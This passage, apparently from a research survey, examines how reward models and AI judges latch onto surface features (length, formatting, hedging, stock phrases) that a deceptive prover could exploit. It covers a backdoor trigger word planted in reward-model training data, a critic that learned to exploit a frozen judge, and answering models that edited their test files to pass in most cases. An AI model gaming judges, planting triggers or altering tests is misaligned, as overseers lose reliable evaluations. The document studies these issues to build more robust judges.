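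*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how five features, including length, affect judges by using pairs of answers that differed in one of them. Reward models and language-model judges preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1 percent of pairs, while a judge with no preference would be expected to choose it in 50 percent. This bias is modest, but it is still a problem if a deceiver can freely lengthen every answer.

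Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested length on mathematics questions because a correct answer can be cut to a minimum or padded without becoming wrong. The padded versions averaged 477 words. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a BERT-style language model, scored padded answers higher, while state-of-the-art models could score them lower. The study suggests that the newer models overcorrect. A deceiver facing one of these judges would do better with a short answer, which it could produce by leaving out a step.

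*One Bias After Another* applies a useful standard for judges of truth. It requires that length make no difference to scores when correctness is the same, so that extra words alone can't lead the judge to prefer a wrong answer. Scores may still be related to length in general.

Length sometimes matters, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports results from Bu and colleagues (2025), who tested two ways of weakening the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy in predicting human preferences, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

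A judge can also favour long answers without responding to length itself. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), also reported there, studied training in which a judge marks answers against a checklist. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them. Under such a checklist, padding an answer with irrelevant text might not raise its score. Only an editing test would separate the effect of padding from that of added substance.

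### Formatting

Formatting can reveal a deceiver to the judge because language models differ in how they use headers, lists and bold type. The judge might also favor an orderly layout because it makes a weak argument look more thorough.

Formatting has a much larger measured effect than length. In the pairs from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, judges preferred the structured answer, such as a list, 89.5 percent of the time. People may like lists too, so the study also measured how often judges and people disagreed about the same pairs. That comparison matters for a reward model meant to predict human preferences, but agreement with people isn't enough for a judge of truth, because formatting doesn't affect whether a solution is correct.

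The UNMASK results show why a benchmark average can hide such a bias. Section headers are associated with chosen answers in the factuality subset, while lists and bold type are associated with rejected answers in the focus subset, where answers with at least three bold passages had an odds ratio of 3.50 for rejection. A judge that favoured formatted answers would therefore gain accuracy on the factuality subset and lose it on the focus subset.

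### Hedging

Honest writers hedge when they are unsure, so a deceiver that states every falsehood flatly would stand out by its confidence. Another deceiver might hedge to avoid making checkable claims. The judge might therefore learn to trust or distrust hedging, depending on the deceiver in its training data.

Judges often start with a bias against hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test set in which expressions of certainty or uncertainty don't affect whether an answer is correct. Most of the language-model judges were biased against both kinds of expression, especially expressions of uncertainty.

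*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how language models express confidence, describes similar findings for reward models. Plain statements scored higher than statements with words that strengthened the claim, and statements with words that weakened it received negative scores. The sign of a score means little for a reward model trained on pairs, so the relevant result is that hedged statements scored below plain ones. The survey also describes a later test that found a bias towards confident answers in both a reward model and a language model trained directly on preferences.

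The survey takes these results as a sign that human preference data are biased against uncertainty. If so, the judge learned this bias before it evaluated any deceiver's answers. The bias helps a deceiver that sounds confident and penalises an honest answer that expresses doubt.

Vague wording also avoids commitment, which helps a deceiver because a judge can't find a wrong step in an answer that doesn't state its steps. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that judges and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs that differed in vagueness, and likewise for technical jargon.

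### A control set that made a judge favour hedging

Further training can change how a judge treats hedging, as a side result of one experiment shows. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two recent reward models to prefer harmful advice. As a control, they trained separate copies on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the label favoured the politer one.

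The politer answers were also 29 percent longer on average and contained 37 percent more hedging words. In 41 percent of pairs they had an exclamation mark, which the other answers never did. Hedging predicted the label in this training set, but imperfectly. In the pair that the researchers print, the rejected answer hedges more, with many words like "might", "usually" and "could".

The researchers then tested one of the models on 799 new pairs of answers, one harmful and one sound, written by a different language model from the one that wrote the training pairs. For each pair, they compared the difference in score with the difference in the number of hedging words. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 when both differences rank the pairs in the same order, was 0.07 before the control training and 0.26 afterwards.

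This result comes closer than the others to showing that a judge learns to rely on a surface feature from its training data. The training labels favoured hedged answers, and after training the judge's scores correlated more strongly with hedging, even on text by another author. The correlation was weaker when the same model was tested before training, so a bias it already had can't explain all of the correlation. With 799 pairs, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.035, so the choice of test pairs is unlikely to explain the rise.

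The correlation is still small. Squared, it means that about 7 percent of the variation in the ranking of score differences goes with hedging. It also doesn't isolate hedging, as an editing test could, because the more hedged answers may have been longer or politer, and the control training favoured those features too. Before this training, the model's scores already had a rank correlation of 0.34 with length. Almost all the configurations in the study were run only once, so another run might give a different figure.

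Another explanation comes from how the training changed the scores. Before it, the sound answer beat the harmful one by 37.1 points on average, and the differences had a standard deviation of 13.3. After the control training, the average lead was 3.0 points and the standard deviation 2.3. Multiplying each correlation by its standard deviation gives a rough size for the association with hedging:

$$0.07 \times 13.3 \approx 0.9, \qquad 0.26 \times 2.3 \approx 0.6$$

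These figures are approximate because they treat rank correlations as ordinary ones, but they suggest that hedging may not change the score by more points than before. Hedging may account for more of the variation in scores because the model now separates sound from harmful advice much less sharply. The models trained on harmful advice would make a good comparison, because their score differences shrank by a similar amount even though hedging was nearly equal in their training pairs. If their correlations with hedging also rose, the hedging in the politer answers would not be the cause of the increase.

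Either way, surface features can matter more after such training, because a smaller lead is easier to reverse. The model preferred the harmful answer in none of the 799 pairs before the control training and in 9.5 percent of them afterwards. The harmful answers in the test set contained more hedging words on average (3.40 compared with 2.63), which Puri and Prakash suggest may explain some of the reversals. Another possible reason they give is that the politer training answers were less specific and the harmful test answers more reassuring.

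In the main experiment, the researchers tried to keep style from revealing which answers were harmful. They generated the harmful and sound answers separately, because a model writing both at once might give them contrasting styles, and they kept length and hedging nearly equal. The models trained on these pairs preferred harmful advice in more than 85 percent of the test pairs, across several subjects and with a different author, so they had evidently learned more than the first author's style. But the harmful answers in both sets came from a similar procedure, and a shared tone of reassurance could account for part of the transfer.

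### Stock phrases and added warnings

A stock phrase is the easiest tell for a deceiver to drop or copy, because replacing it leaves the rest of the answer intact. Editing tests are simple for the same reason. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses them to look for reversed preferences. Let $y^w$ be the answer that people prefer and $y^l$ the other one, and let a tilde mark the edited versions. A reward model $R$ is unstable on a prompt $x$ if an edit that keeps the content and the human preference produces

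$$R(x,y^w) > R(x,y^l) \quad\text{but}\quad R(\tilde x,\tilde y^w) < R(\tilde x,\tilde y^l)$$

In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The reward model at first preferred the answer August 2, 1776 to July 4, 1776. The researchers then added a warning to the August answer that it "may be harmful or misleading", and a sentence to the July answer saying that it was helpful and safe. The model then preferred the July answer, although neither date had changed.

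This shows that added phrases can outweigh the content, but the edit changed both answers at once, so it can't show whether the warning or the reassurance mattered more. The warning is also more than style, because a person who read it as the writer's own comment might reasonably trust the answer less. A neutral stock phrase would test shortcut learning more cleanly.

The same study reversed preferences by paraphrasing. It found the words that most affected the score, had GPT-4o replace them with others of similar meaning, and repeated this until the preference reversed. Because the procedure searches for a reversal, a success shows only that a damaging paraphrase exists, and ordinary rewording might not have the same effect. The search is still relevant to judges because a deceiver trained against a judge also searches for wording that raises the score it receives.

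In the study's most extreme case, an attacker planted a trigger word, "SUDO", in the reward model's training data. Adding the word to a prompt then reversed the model's preference between two answers about peach production. The word has nothing to do with peaches, so the model must have learned its effect from the data. However, the attacker made this correlation much more consistent than one produced by a deceiver's habits is likely to be.

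### Changing the content without changing the style

Researchers can also keep an answer's style the same and change whether it is correct. If a judge relies only on style, its score should not change. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test on reward models that estimate whether a mathematical solution is correct. They left each solution unchanged and either removed the question, replaced it with a different one or put random numbers in it.

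Removing the question changed the scores least, and replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most. The researchers conclude from the small effect of removal that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, with little regard to the problem. But the large effect of the random numbers suggests that these judges do compare the solution with the question when they have it. A solution to a problem about 42 books is usually wrong if the number in the question is changed to 57, and a judge that ignored the question would have given it the same score as before.

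The researchers also had reward models choose the best of eight solutions by a small Llama model. One reward model was trained to score whole solutions and the other to score individual steps. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solution on four mathematics benchmarks:

| What the reward model read | Whole-solution model | Step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 24.8% | 24.8% |
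| The question and the solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| The solution alone | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| The solution with another problem's question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

The reward models kept about three quarters of the improvement from selection when the question was removed, but lost all of it when they were given the wrong question. That loss would not have occurred if they had been judging only the style or internal coherence of the solutions. When the solutions came from a stronger Qwen model, removing the question lowered accuracy only from 66.5 to 66.1 percent, but selection had added only about two points there, so there was little improvement to lose.

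Success without the question doesn't prove that a judge uses a shortcut either. Removing part of the input revealed telltale wording in the inference datasets, but a mathematical solution often repeats the numbers from the question, so a judge can check the arithmetic from the solution alone. The remaining accuracy may come partly from checking the arithmetic and partly from style. The library problem would help separate the two, because the solution that answers 126 contains no false step, and only a judge that knows the question asks for both days can see the error. Testing judges on many errors of this kind, with and without the question, would show how much they depend on the question.

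### An insistent critic and a frozen judge

Surface features can influence a judge even if it has never been trained on the opponent using them. An example is the frozen judge that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used to train a solver and a critic on competition mathematics.

Debating a critic helped the solver. When the researchers trained a solver alone against the judge, the reward from the judge kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. When they added a critic, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. This closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers.

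The critic pointed out specific mistakes when there were some, but it also used bold type and capitals and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In preliminary experiments with no limit on the critic's visible output, the critic learned to exploit the judge, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited the length of what the judge could see but let the critic reason privately at any length.

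The judge's weights never changed, so it can't have learned to respond to capitals from this critic. More likely, the critic found a weakness the judge already had. But the transcripts alone don't show that bold type and capitals raised the critic's reward. They may have spread because they appeared alongside arguments that persuaded the judge, and a longer critique has room for more misleading arguments. Removing the bold type and capitals from saved critiques and having the judge rescore those critiques would show whether it responds to the formatting.

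The length limit could also cut out valid objections to subtle errors. Retraining the judge on the debates might be a better remedy for this habit. If the critic writes in capitals whether the solution is right or wrong, capitals don't predict the correct verdict, and training on correctness labels would not reward the judge for responding to them. If the critic uses capitals mainly when it has no real error to point to, the retrained judge could learn to treat them as a sign that the solution is right.

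## Changes to training that favour checking the content

In the judge with two weights, a feature's contribution to the score initially grows at a rate of ½a²(2p − 1), where a is the feature's strength and p is its predictivity. A developer can therefore favour the content feature by making it stronger or by making the tell less predictive. Other methods keep the data the same and change how much each example or learned feature counts in training.

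### Adding counterexamples

The tell in the earlier example has strength 3 and is right for 85 percent of the answers, so the other 15 percent are counterexamples. The content feature has strength 1 and is right for 95 percent of the answers. Suppose the developer raises the share of counterexamples and the content feature stays equally reliable.

| Share of counterexamples | Tell's predictivity | Tell's initial growth | Content feature's initial growth |
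|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.85 | 3.15 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 60% | 0.40 | −0.90 | 0.45 |

At 50 percent, the answers that fit the tell and the answers that contradict it have equal and opposite effects on the tell's weight, so it stays at zero. It remains there later in training if the tell's errors are independent of the content feature's. Above 50 percent, the judge starts to favour the deceiver's style. The newer reward models that mark down long answers may have been overcorrected in this way.

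To raise the share of counterexamples from 15 to 50 percent in a set of 1,000 answers without discarding any, the developer has to add 700 counterexamples, and it matters which ones. Suppose the original set has 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, and all 700 additions are correct answers in the deceiver's style. The tell's predictivity is then exactly 0.5, but 85 percent of the answers in the honest style are correct, compared with 65 percent of those in the deceiver's style. A judge with a constant term can use it to account for the surplus of correct answers and still use the style to help predict which answers are correct. Adding 350 correct answers in the deceiver's style and 350 wrong ones in the honest style avoids this, because half the answers in each style are then correct.

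Rewriting every answer in one style may not get the judge to check the content, though it seems like an easier method. Sun and colleagues found that stylistic traits that identify an author can survive paraphrasing, and the rewriting model may correct the error that the judge is supposed to find.

### Counterexamples for tells nobody has named

Writing counterexamples to a shortcut requires knowing what the shortcut is. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method meant to avoid this requirement by editing only the content. A language model first lists the qualities that should determine how good an answer to a given question is, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing the rest as little as possible, and the reward model learns to prefer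 the better version.

For the library problem, this would pair the solution that ends in 168 with a copy that leaves out the final addition. Both open with "Of course!", so the training step would teach the judge to notice the missing addition, though the step may be small because the two solutions are so similar.

Crome also trains on ties. The researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and train the reward model to score them equally. With Δ for the gap between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

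$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when either answer leads by 2. A judge that gave "Of course!" two points more than "Great!" would incur the higher loss whenever the two library answers appeared under a question about, say, the boiling point of water. A judge could get around this by learning to ignore greetings only when the answer doesn't fit the question.

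Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on a public set of preference data and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons which don't depend on the question. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, for judges built on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2:

| Training | Judge that reads both answers, all tasks | Same judge, reasoning tasks | Judge that scores one answer at a time, all tasks | Same judge, difficult chat |
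|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 58.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 87.3% | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 94.4% | 85.5% | 65.8% |

The gain on reasoning tasks is encouraging for anyone who wants a judge that assesses correctness, but on difficult chat Crome did worse than RRM in three of six comparisons across base models and types of judge.

The researchers also tested the judges on answers altered in 23 ways that should not affect their quality, such as paraphrases, stray punctuation and irrelevant code. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of the 23, although it had not trained on any of them. It still lost 19.8 percent of its accuracy on the altered answers, compared with 21.5 percent for RRM. Crome therefore seems to have improved the judge overall more than it reduced the judge's sensitivity to wording.

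Every version of Crome with ties did better than one with only the edited pairs. One alternative to unrelated questions was to correct the content of the worse answer, keep its style, and label the result a tie with the better answer. In the library example, that means fixing the "Great!" solution so that it reaches 168. Training with these corrected answers gave the best results on the altered answers, while training with unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench itself. Srivastava and colleagues prefer unrelated questions because they require no rewriting, which can change the content by accident.

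### Keeping old deceivers in the training data

Answers from earlier rounds are another source of counterexamples for co-trained judges. Kirchner and colleagues already mix old solutions with new ones, as do Kim and Lee.

Mixing answers from earlier rounds into the training data weakens a tell only if the tell changes between rounds. Suppose that in one round 90 percent of correct solutions open with "Of course!" and 90 percent of wrong ones with "Great!", and in the next round the greetings are swapped. A judge trained on either round alone can classify 90 percent of its training answers by the greeting, but fails when the greetings swap again. If it trains on equal numbers from both rounds, classifying by the greeting is right only half the time, so the judge gains nothing from it. But if the deceiver opens with "Great!" in both rounds, adding the old answers doesn't weaken the tell. Mixing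 answers from several deceivers works the same way and has the same limit, because language models share some habits.

Two studies from 2026 train a discriminator, a model that learns to tell a generator's text from reference text, while the generator learns to fool it. Their results show how a judge behaves over time when it is trained alongside the model it judges, but they are only indirect evidence of whether it can find the truth.

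In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained small student models to imitate answers from a teacher, GPT-5 Chat. In this method, the discriminator usually compares the teacher's answers only with the student's current ones. They replaced half of each batch with earlier comparisons, each consisting of a question, the teacher's answer and an old student answer. Students trained this way scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher on average, depending on the student and the model grading the answers.

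In one run, the researchers also measured the discriminator's accuracy on new student answers before each of 748 updates. With old answers in the mixture, accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times, and its lowest value was 46.1 percent instead of 41.4. Below chance, the discriminator preferred the student's answers to the teacher's more often than not, as would happen if the student had just swapped a habit the discriminator relied on. The students also differed between the runs, so the steadier accuracy may not be entirely due to a better discriminator. The pool of old answers held 4,096 comparisons, enough for only the last 16 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about deceivers from much earlier in training.

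Ma and colleagues prove what a perfect discriminator would compute in this game. Let τ(y|x) be the probability that the teacher gives answer y to question x, and q(y|x) the same probability for the mixture of student answers. The best score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer to the question. A wrong answer that the teacher gives twice as often as the students do would score 0.69 above a correct answer that both give equally often. Old answers change q and so change the score, but truth enters only to the extent that the teacher is right more often than its students.

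In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) reward a generator for answers that pass an automatic check and also look human. They multiply the two rewards, so an answer that fails the check earns nothing. When they train the discriminator, which judges whether an answer looks human, they include only model answers that have passed the check. Half of these are recent, and the other half are a random sample of everything that has passed so far. The main experiments vary other parts of the method, so they don't show how much the old answers contribute.

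If the discriminator trains only on answers that passed, the human and model texts no longer differ in correctness, so it has little but style to learn. That suits a method for imitating human style, but a judge of truth needs training data in which the two groups match in style and differ in correctness.

One of their comparisons comes close to showing what happens without such an arrangement. The discriminator learned to tell human fixes for bugs in short Python programs from the model's, and this time it saw the model's failed fixes as well. Only about half of the model's fixes were correct at first, so if the human fixes were all correct, correctness alone would have identified the source of about 75 percent of the fixes. Yet a generator trained only to fool this discriminator learned to make small, human-looking edits and did not get better at fixing bugs. Damani and colleagues conclude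 that the style of an edit is easier to imitate than its correctness. The discriminator may also have been unable to check the code without running it.

In another experiment, a discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories fluctuated widely during training. Length was then hidden from the discriminator by having another language model first reduce each story to a description of its plot, style and tone. This made training steadier, and the stories earned more reward. A judge of mathematics could also read summaries, but a summary might well omit the faulty step.

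### Giving the exceptions more weight

A developer who can't get more counterexamples can give more weight to the existing ones. In the set of 1,000 answers, multiplying the weight of each of the 150 counterexamples by 5.7 has the same effect on the first training step as adding 700 new ones. But reweighting adds no evidence, and a judge that can memorise its exceptions, like the linear model of Puli and colleagues, can memorise 150 heavily weighted ones just as well. Reweighting is also impossible if a tell has no exceptions, as when a sneaky prover is always wrong.

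The simplest version of this method groups the examples by label and by whether they contain the tell, then gives each group equal weight. GroupDRO, a widely used alternative, keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss. Both require the developer to know the tell and to mark every training example that has it.

Fazla and Hashemi propose a method that doesn't require this. They first train a network to be as biased as possible by giving more weight, after every pass through the data, to the examples that are already easiest for it. They then freeze this network and train a second, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second's output before computing the loss. Little error remains on examples where the first network is already confident and right, so the second learns mainly from the other examples. Both networks then give each training example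 a difficulty score. The method selects a tenth of the data, starting with examples that were hard for the biased network, which are mostly counterexamples. An ordinary network then trains on that tenth.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group in four image datasets. Each method's figure comes from either its original publication or a later one, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Where it needs the shortcut marked | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
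|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Equal weight for each group | Training and validation data | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 58.7% | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.1% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% |
| Selection by Fazla and Hashemi | Nowhere | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

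On Waterbirds, the selected tenth raised accuracy on the worst group by almost 11 points but lowered average accuracy from 98.0 to 92.8 percent. Using this method would therefore leave a developer worse off if the deceiver never changed.

The method also assumes that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. This is plausible when a network classifies birds by their backgrounds, but a pretrained judge that easily spots arithmetic errors might learn to check the content first. The method would then treat that checking as the bias to correct. Wrongly labelled answers are another risk, because the method may treat them as counterexamples to the shortcut.

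### Retraining the last layer and removing directions

A network that follows a shortcut has often learned the right feature as well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained image networks in the ordinary way, then retrained only the last layer on a small set of examples in which the shortcut didn't predict the label. On Waterbirds, this did about as well as methods that need the background marked in every training image. The networks had learned to represent the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final score.

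Last-layer retraining would take little compute to try on a judge, because only the final weights change. The developer needs perhaps a few hundred answers, and it is essential that style and correctness are unrelated in them. There is some reason to expect the method to work, since Goel and colleagues found clear signals of planted errors in models whose answers didn't reflect them. It can't work if the representation lacks a feature for correctness, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth was hard to read once checking it took several steps. The lie detectors described earlier were also mostly linear classifiers on frozen representations, and several failed on new kinds of lie.

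Instead of finding better weights, a developer can remove the tell from the representation. If a direction v of length 1 carries the greeting, the projection

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

leaves a representation from which no linear judge can read the greeting along that direction. The developer has to know the tell to find v. The projection also removes whatever part of the content feature lies along v. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, the content feature keeps 80 percent of its strength, and its initial growth falls to 64 percent of what it was. A judge with further nonlinear layers might also recover the greeting from traces in other directions.

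Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), uses projections during training, a method that does not require identifying the shortcut beforehand. It builds on the observation that the strongest directions in a network's weights settle early. The thesis reports that projected training overcomes spurious correlations in simple settings, and that networks from later rounds of the procedure represented more of the information in photographs than networks from early rounds. But in a test on shifted image data, groups of networks trained this way did not appear to do better than groups of independently trained networks. In language modelling, several other ways of making networks learn different features also failed to beat independent training.

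Some causal reward models build the separation into training instead. Srivastava and colleagues mention earlier work that penalises a reward model for depending on spurious features listed in advance. A more ambitious design would divide the representation into a part for content and a part for style, and compute the score from the content part alone. But the labels don't show which part a feature belongs in. If every wrong answer in the training data opens with "Great!", a judge can lower its loss by encoding that word in the content part. This design therefore still needs counterexamples, or someone to specify what counts as style.

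### Making the content easier to use

Strengthening the content feature doesn't require knowing what the tell is. In the two-weight judge, raising the content feature's strength from 1 to 3 raises its initial growth from 0.45 to 4.05, above the tell's 3.15. At a strength of about 2.65, the two initially grow at the same rate.

The most direct way to get a judge to check the content is to give it a reference answer. A judge given 168 as the answer to the library problem only has to compare it with 126. But a developer who has a reference answer for every problem can grade the final answers automatically, so a judge is needed mainly for problems without one. A judge trained with reference answers may also never learn to check answers without them.

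Tools can do the parts of a check that a language model does badly. A calculator will confirm that 3 × 42 is 126, and running a program will show whether it passes its tests. A deceiver can still get past both. The calculator wouldn't reveal the step missing from the sneaky library solution. Damani and colleagues include an arithmetic task in which the answering model returns both its solution and the test file that checks it. Models trained only to pass the test learned to edit the file, and did so in more than 96 percent of cases even when a penalty kept them close to their starting behaviour. Adding the discriminator cut the rate to 1 percent. The tell was useful here because an edited test file is a good sign of cheating.

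Checking a solution step by step breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. This method can also miss an omission unless the judge checks whether the steps answer the question. The evidence that it helps is mixed. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the reward model that scored individual steps chose slightly less accurate solutions than the one that scored whole solutions, though the two models may have differed in other ways.

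### Supervising the judge's reasons

Some judges write an explanation before giving a verdict, and a developer can train on the explanation as well. Tells are then less useful to the judge than when it is trained on labels alone. For example, a judge may recognise from a greeting that a sneaky prover wrote an eight-step solution, but it still has to read the steps to name the faulty one.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such judges reach the right verdict for unsound reasons. In their example, someone says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic answer with a clinical one. It correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but explains its choice by saying that the answer uses a bulleted list.

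To find such cases at scale, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, it combined comments from several human reviewers. For the other datasets, it received the right verdict and explained it. Gemini 3 Pro then picked out the points that decided the reference verdict and checked whether the judge's explanation identified them. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose explanations failed this check.

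It was common even among strong judges. On HelpSteer3, the rate was 11.7 percent for GPT-5 with extended reasoning and 20.5 percent for its chat version. Lai and colleagues say that reasoning reduces the rate. It did for most models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate with reasoning on all three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 5.6 percent, which is hard to interpret because the same model wrote the reference explanations and did the grading.

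The researchers then trained two Qwen models as judges by reinforcement learning. One version of each got a reward of 1 for a right verdict. The other, R-Align, got that reward only if a grader also found that the explanation matched the reference. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter model:

| Judge | HelpSteer3, right verdicts | Of these, unsound | RewardBench 2, right verdicts | Of these, unsound | PPE-Preference, right verdicts | Of these, unsound |
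|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 20.1% | 65.2% | 36.9% |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 29.0% | 65.7% | 45.7% |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 14.6% | 65.7% | 26.9% |

Training on verdicts alone made this judge slightly more accurate but its explanations worse on all three benchmarks. Shortcut learning would explain this, but the explanations might also have worsened simply because training didn't reward them. The smaller, 8-billion-parameter model showed the same effect on two benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3 its rate of unsound explanations fell slightly, from 45.8 to 44.6 percent. R-Align lowered the rate for both models on every benchmark, but the larger R-Align judge still gave a right verdict with a sound explanation for only 54 percent of the pairs in HelpSteer3.

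Unsound explanations may matter when another model trains against the judge. Lai and colleagues compared the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge with RRM-32B, a specialised judge unrelated to the RRM training method above. The two were almost equally accurate on the benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3 the spurious correctness rate was 59.0 percent for RRM-32B and 40.0 percent for Qwen. A model trained against the Qwen judge kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B earned more and more reward as its performance collapsed. The comparison can't establish that unsound explanations caused this difference, because it covers only two judges, which also differed in size and training. Lai and colleagues also report that models trained against R-Align judges did better on science, coding and following instructions.

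This evidence has a serious gap, because a judge's explanation may not cause the verdict that follows it. A judge could decide by the bulleted list, then write about sympathy because the grader rewards that. Editing tests would settle this. If adding or removing bullets changes an R-Align judge's verdicts as often as it did before training, the training improved only the explanations. The check can also mark a judge wrong for finding a good reason that the reference lacks.

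Prover-verifier games are a natural place to try this kind of supervision. The sneaky prover has to plant an error, so it could record the altered step in a note hidden from the verifier. The training labels would then include the error's location, with almost no extra work beyond checking that the notes were accurate.

### When the next tell takes over

If training removes one tell, the judge may learn another instead. Suppose the deceiver in the two-weight example also uses section headings, a tell with strength 2 that is right 85 percent of the time. The initial growth of the weight on headings is ½ × 4 × 0.7 = 1.4. After the developer has added enough counterexamples to stop the judge from learning the greeting, the judge still learns the headings three times as fast as the content.

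The greeting had also been slowing the judge's learning of the headings through gradient starvation, to a rate of about 0.7 if the two tells make their mistakes independently. Removing the greeting restores that rate to 1.4. The judge's learning of the content feature speeds up by the same factor, so the ratio between the two rates stays the same.

Image networks behave similarly. In *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) report that shortcuts come in multiples and that mitigating one amplifies others. Fazla and Hashemi's selection method did well on UrbanCars-B, which comes from that work, but their accuracy measure defines the groups by a single shortcut, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal a growing reliance on a second.

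With text, the best reason to worry is that an author leaves many stylistic cues. A judge that can't use headings and greetings could rely on vocabulary instead, which was usually enough for Sun and colleagues' classifier to identify which model wrote a text.

Crome, however, improved accuracy on most of the 23 kinds of altered answer without training on any of them, which is some evidence that correcting for one surface feature at a time isn't the only option. Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised model, the error in the learned reward depends only logarithmically on the number of spurious features. With a fixed number of examples, going from 100 such features to 10,000 would make the problem only moderately harder. The proof assumes that a rewrite can change one content feature and leave everything else unchanged, which language models can't guarantee.

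The choice of counterexamples also affects how many tells survive. Removing "Great!" from the deceiver's wrong answers removes the greeting but leaves the headings and vocabulary. If the deceiver also writes correct answers and the honest side also writes wrong ones, every habit tied to the author becomes a weaker clue, including habits nobody has noticed. But a model may write differently when it is told to plant an error, as the crowd workers did when they wrote false sentences to order. Its correct answers won't contain those marks, so the judge can still rely on them. A reward such as SRC may help here, because it gives the sneaky prover an incentive to drop any habit that the verifier has learned to recognise.
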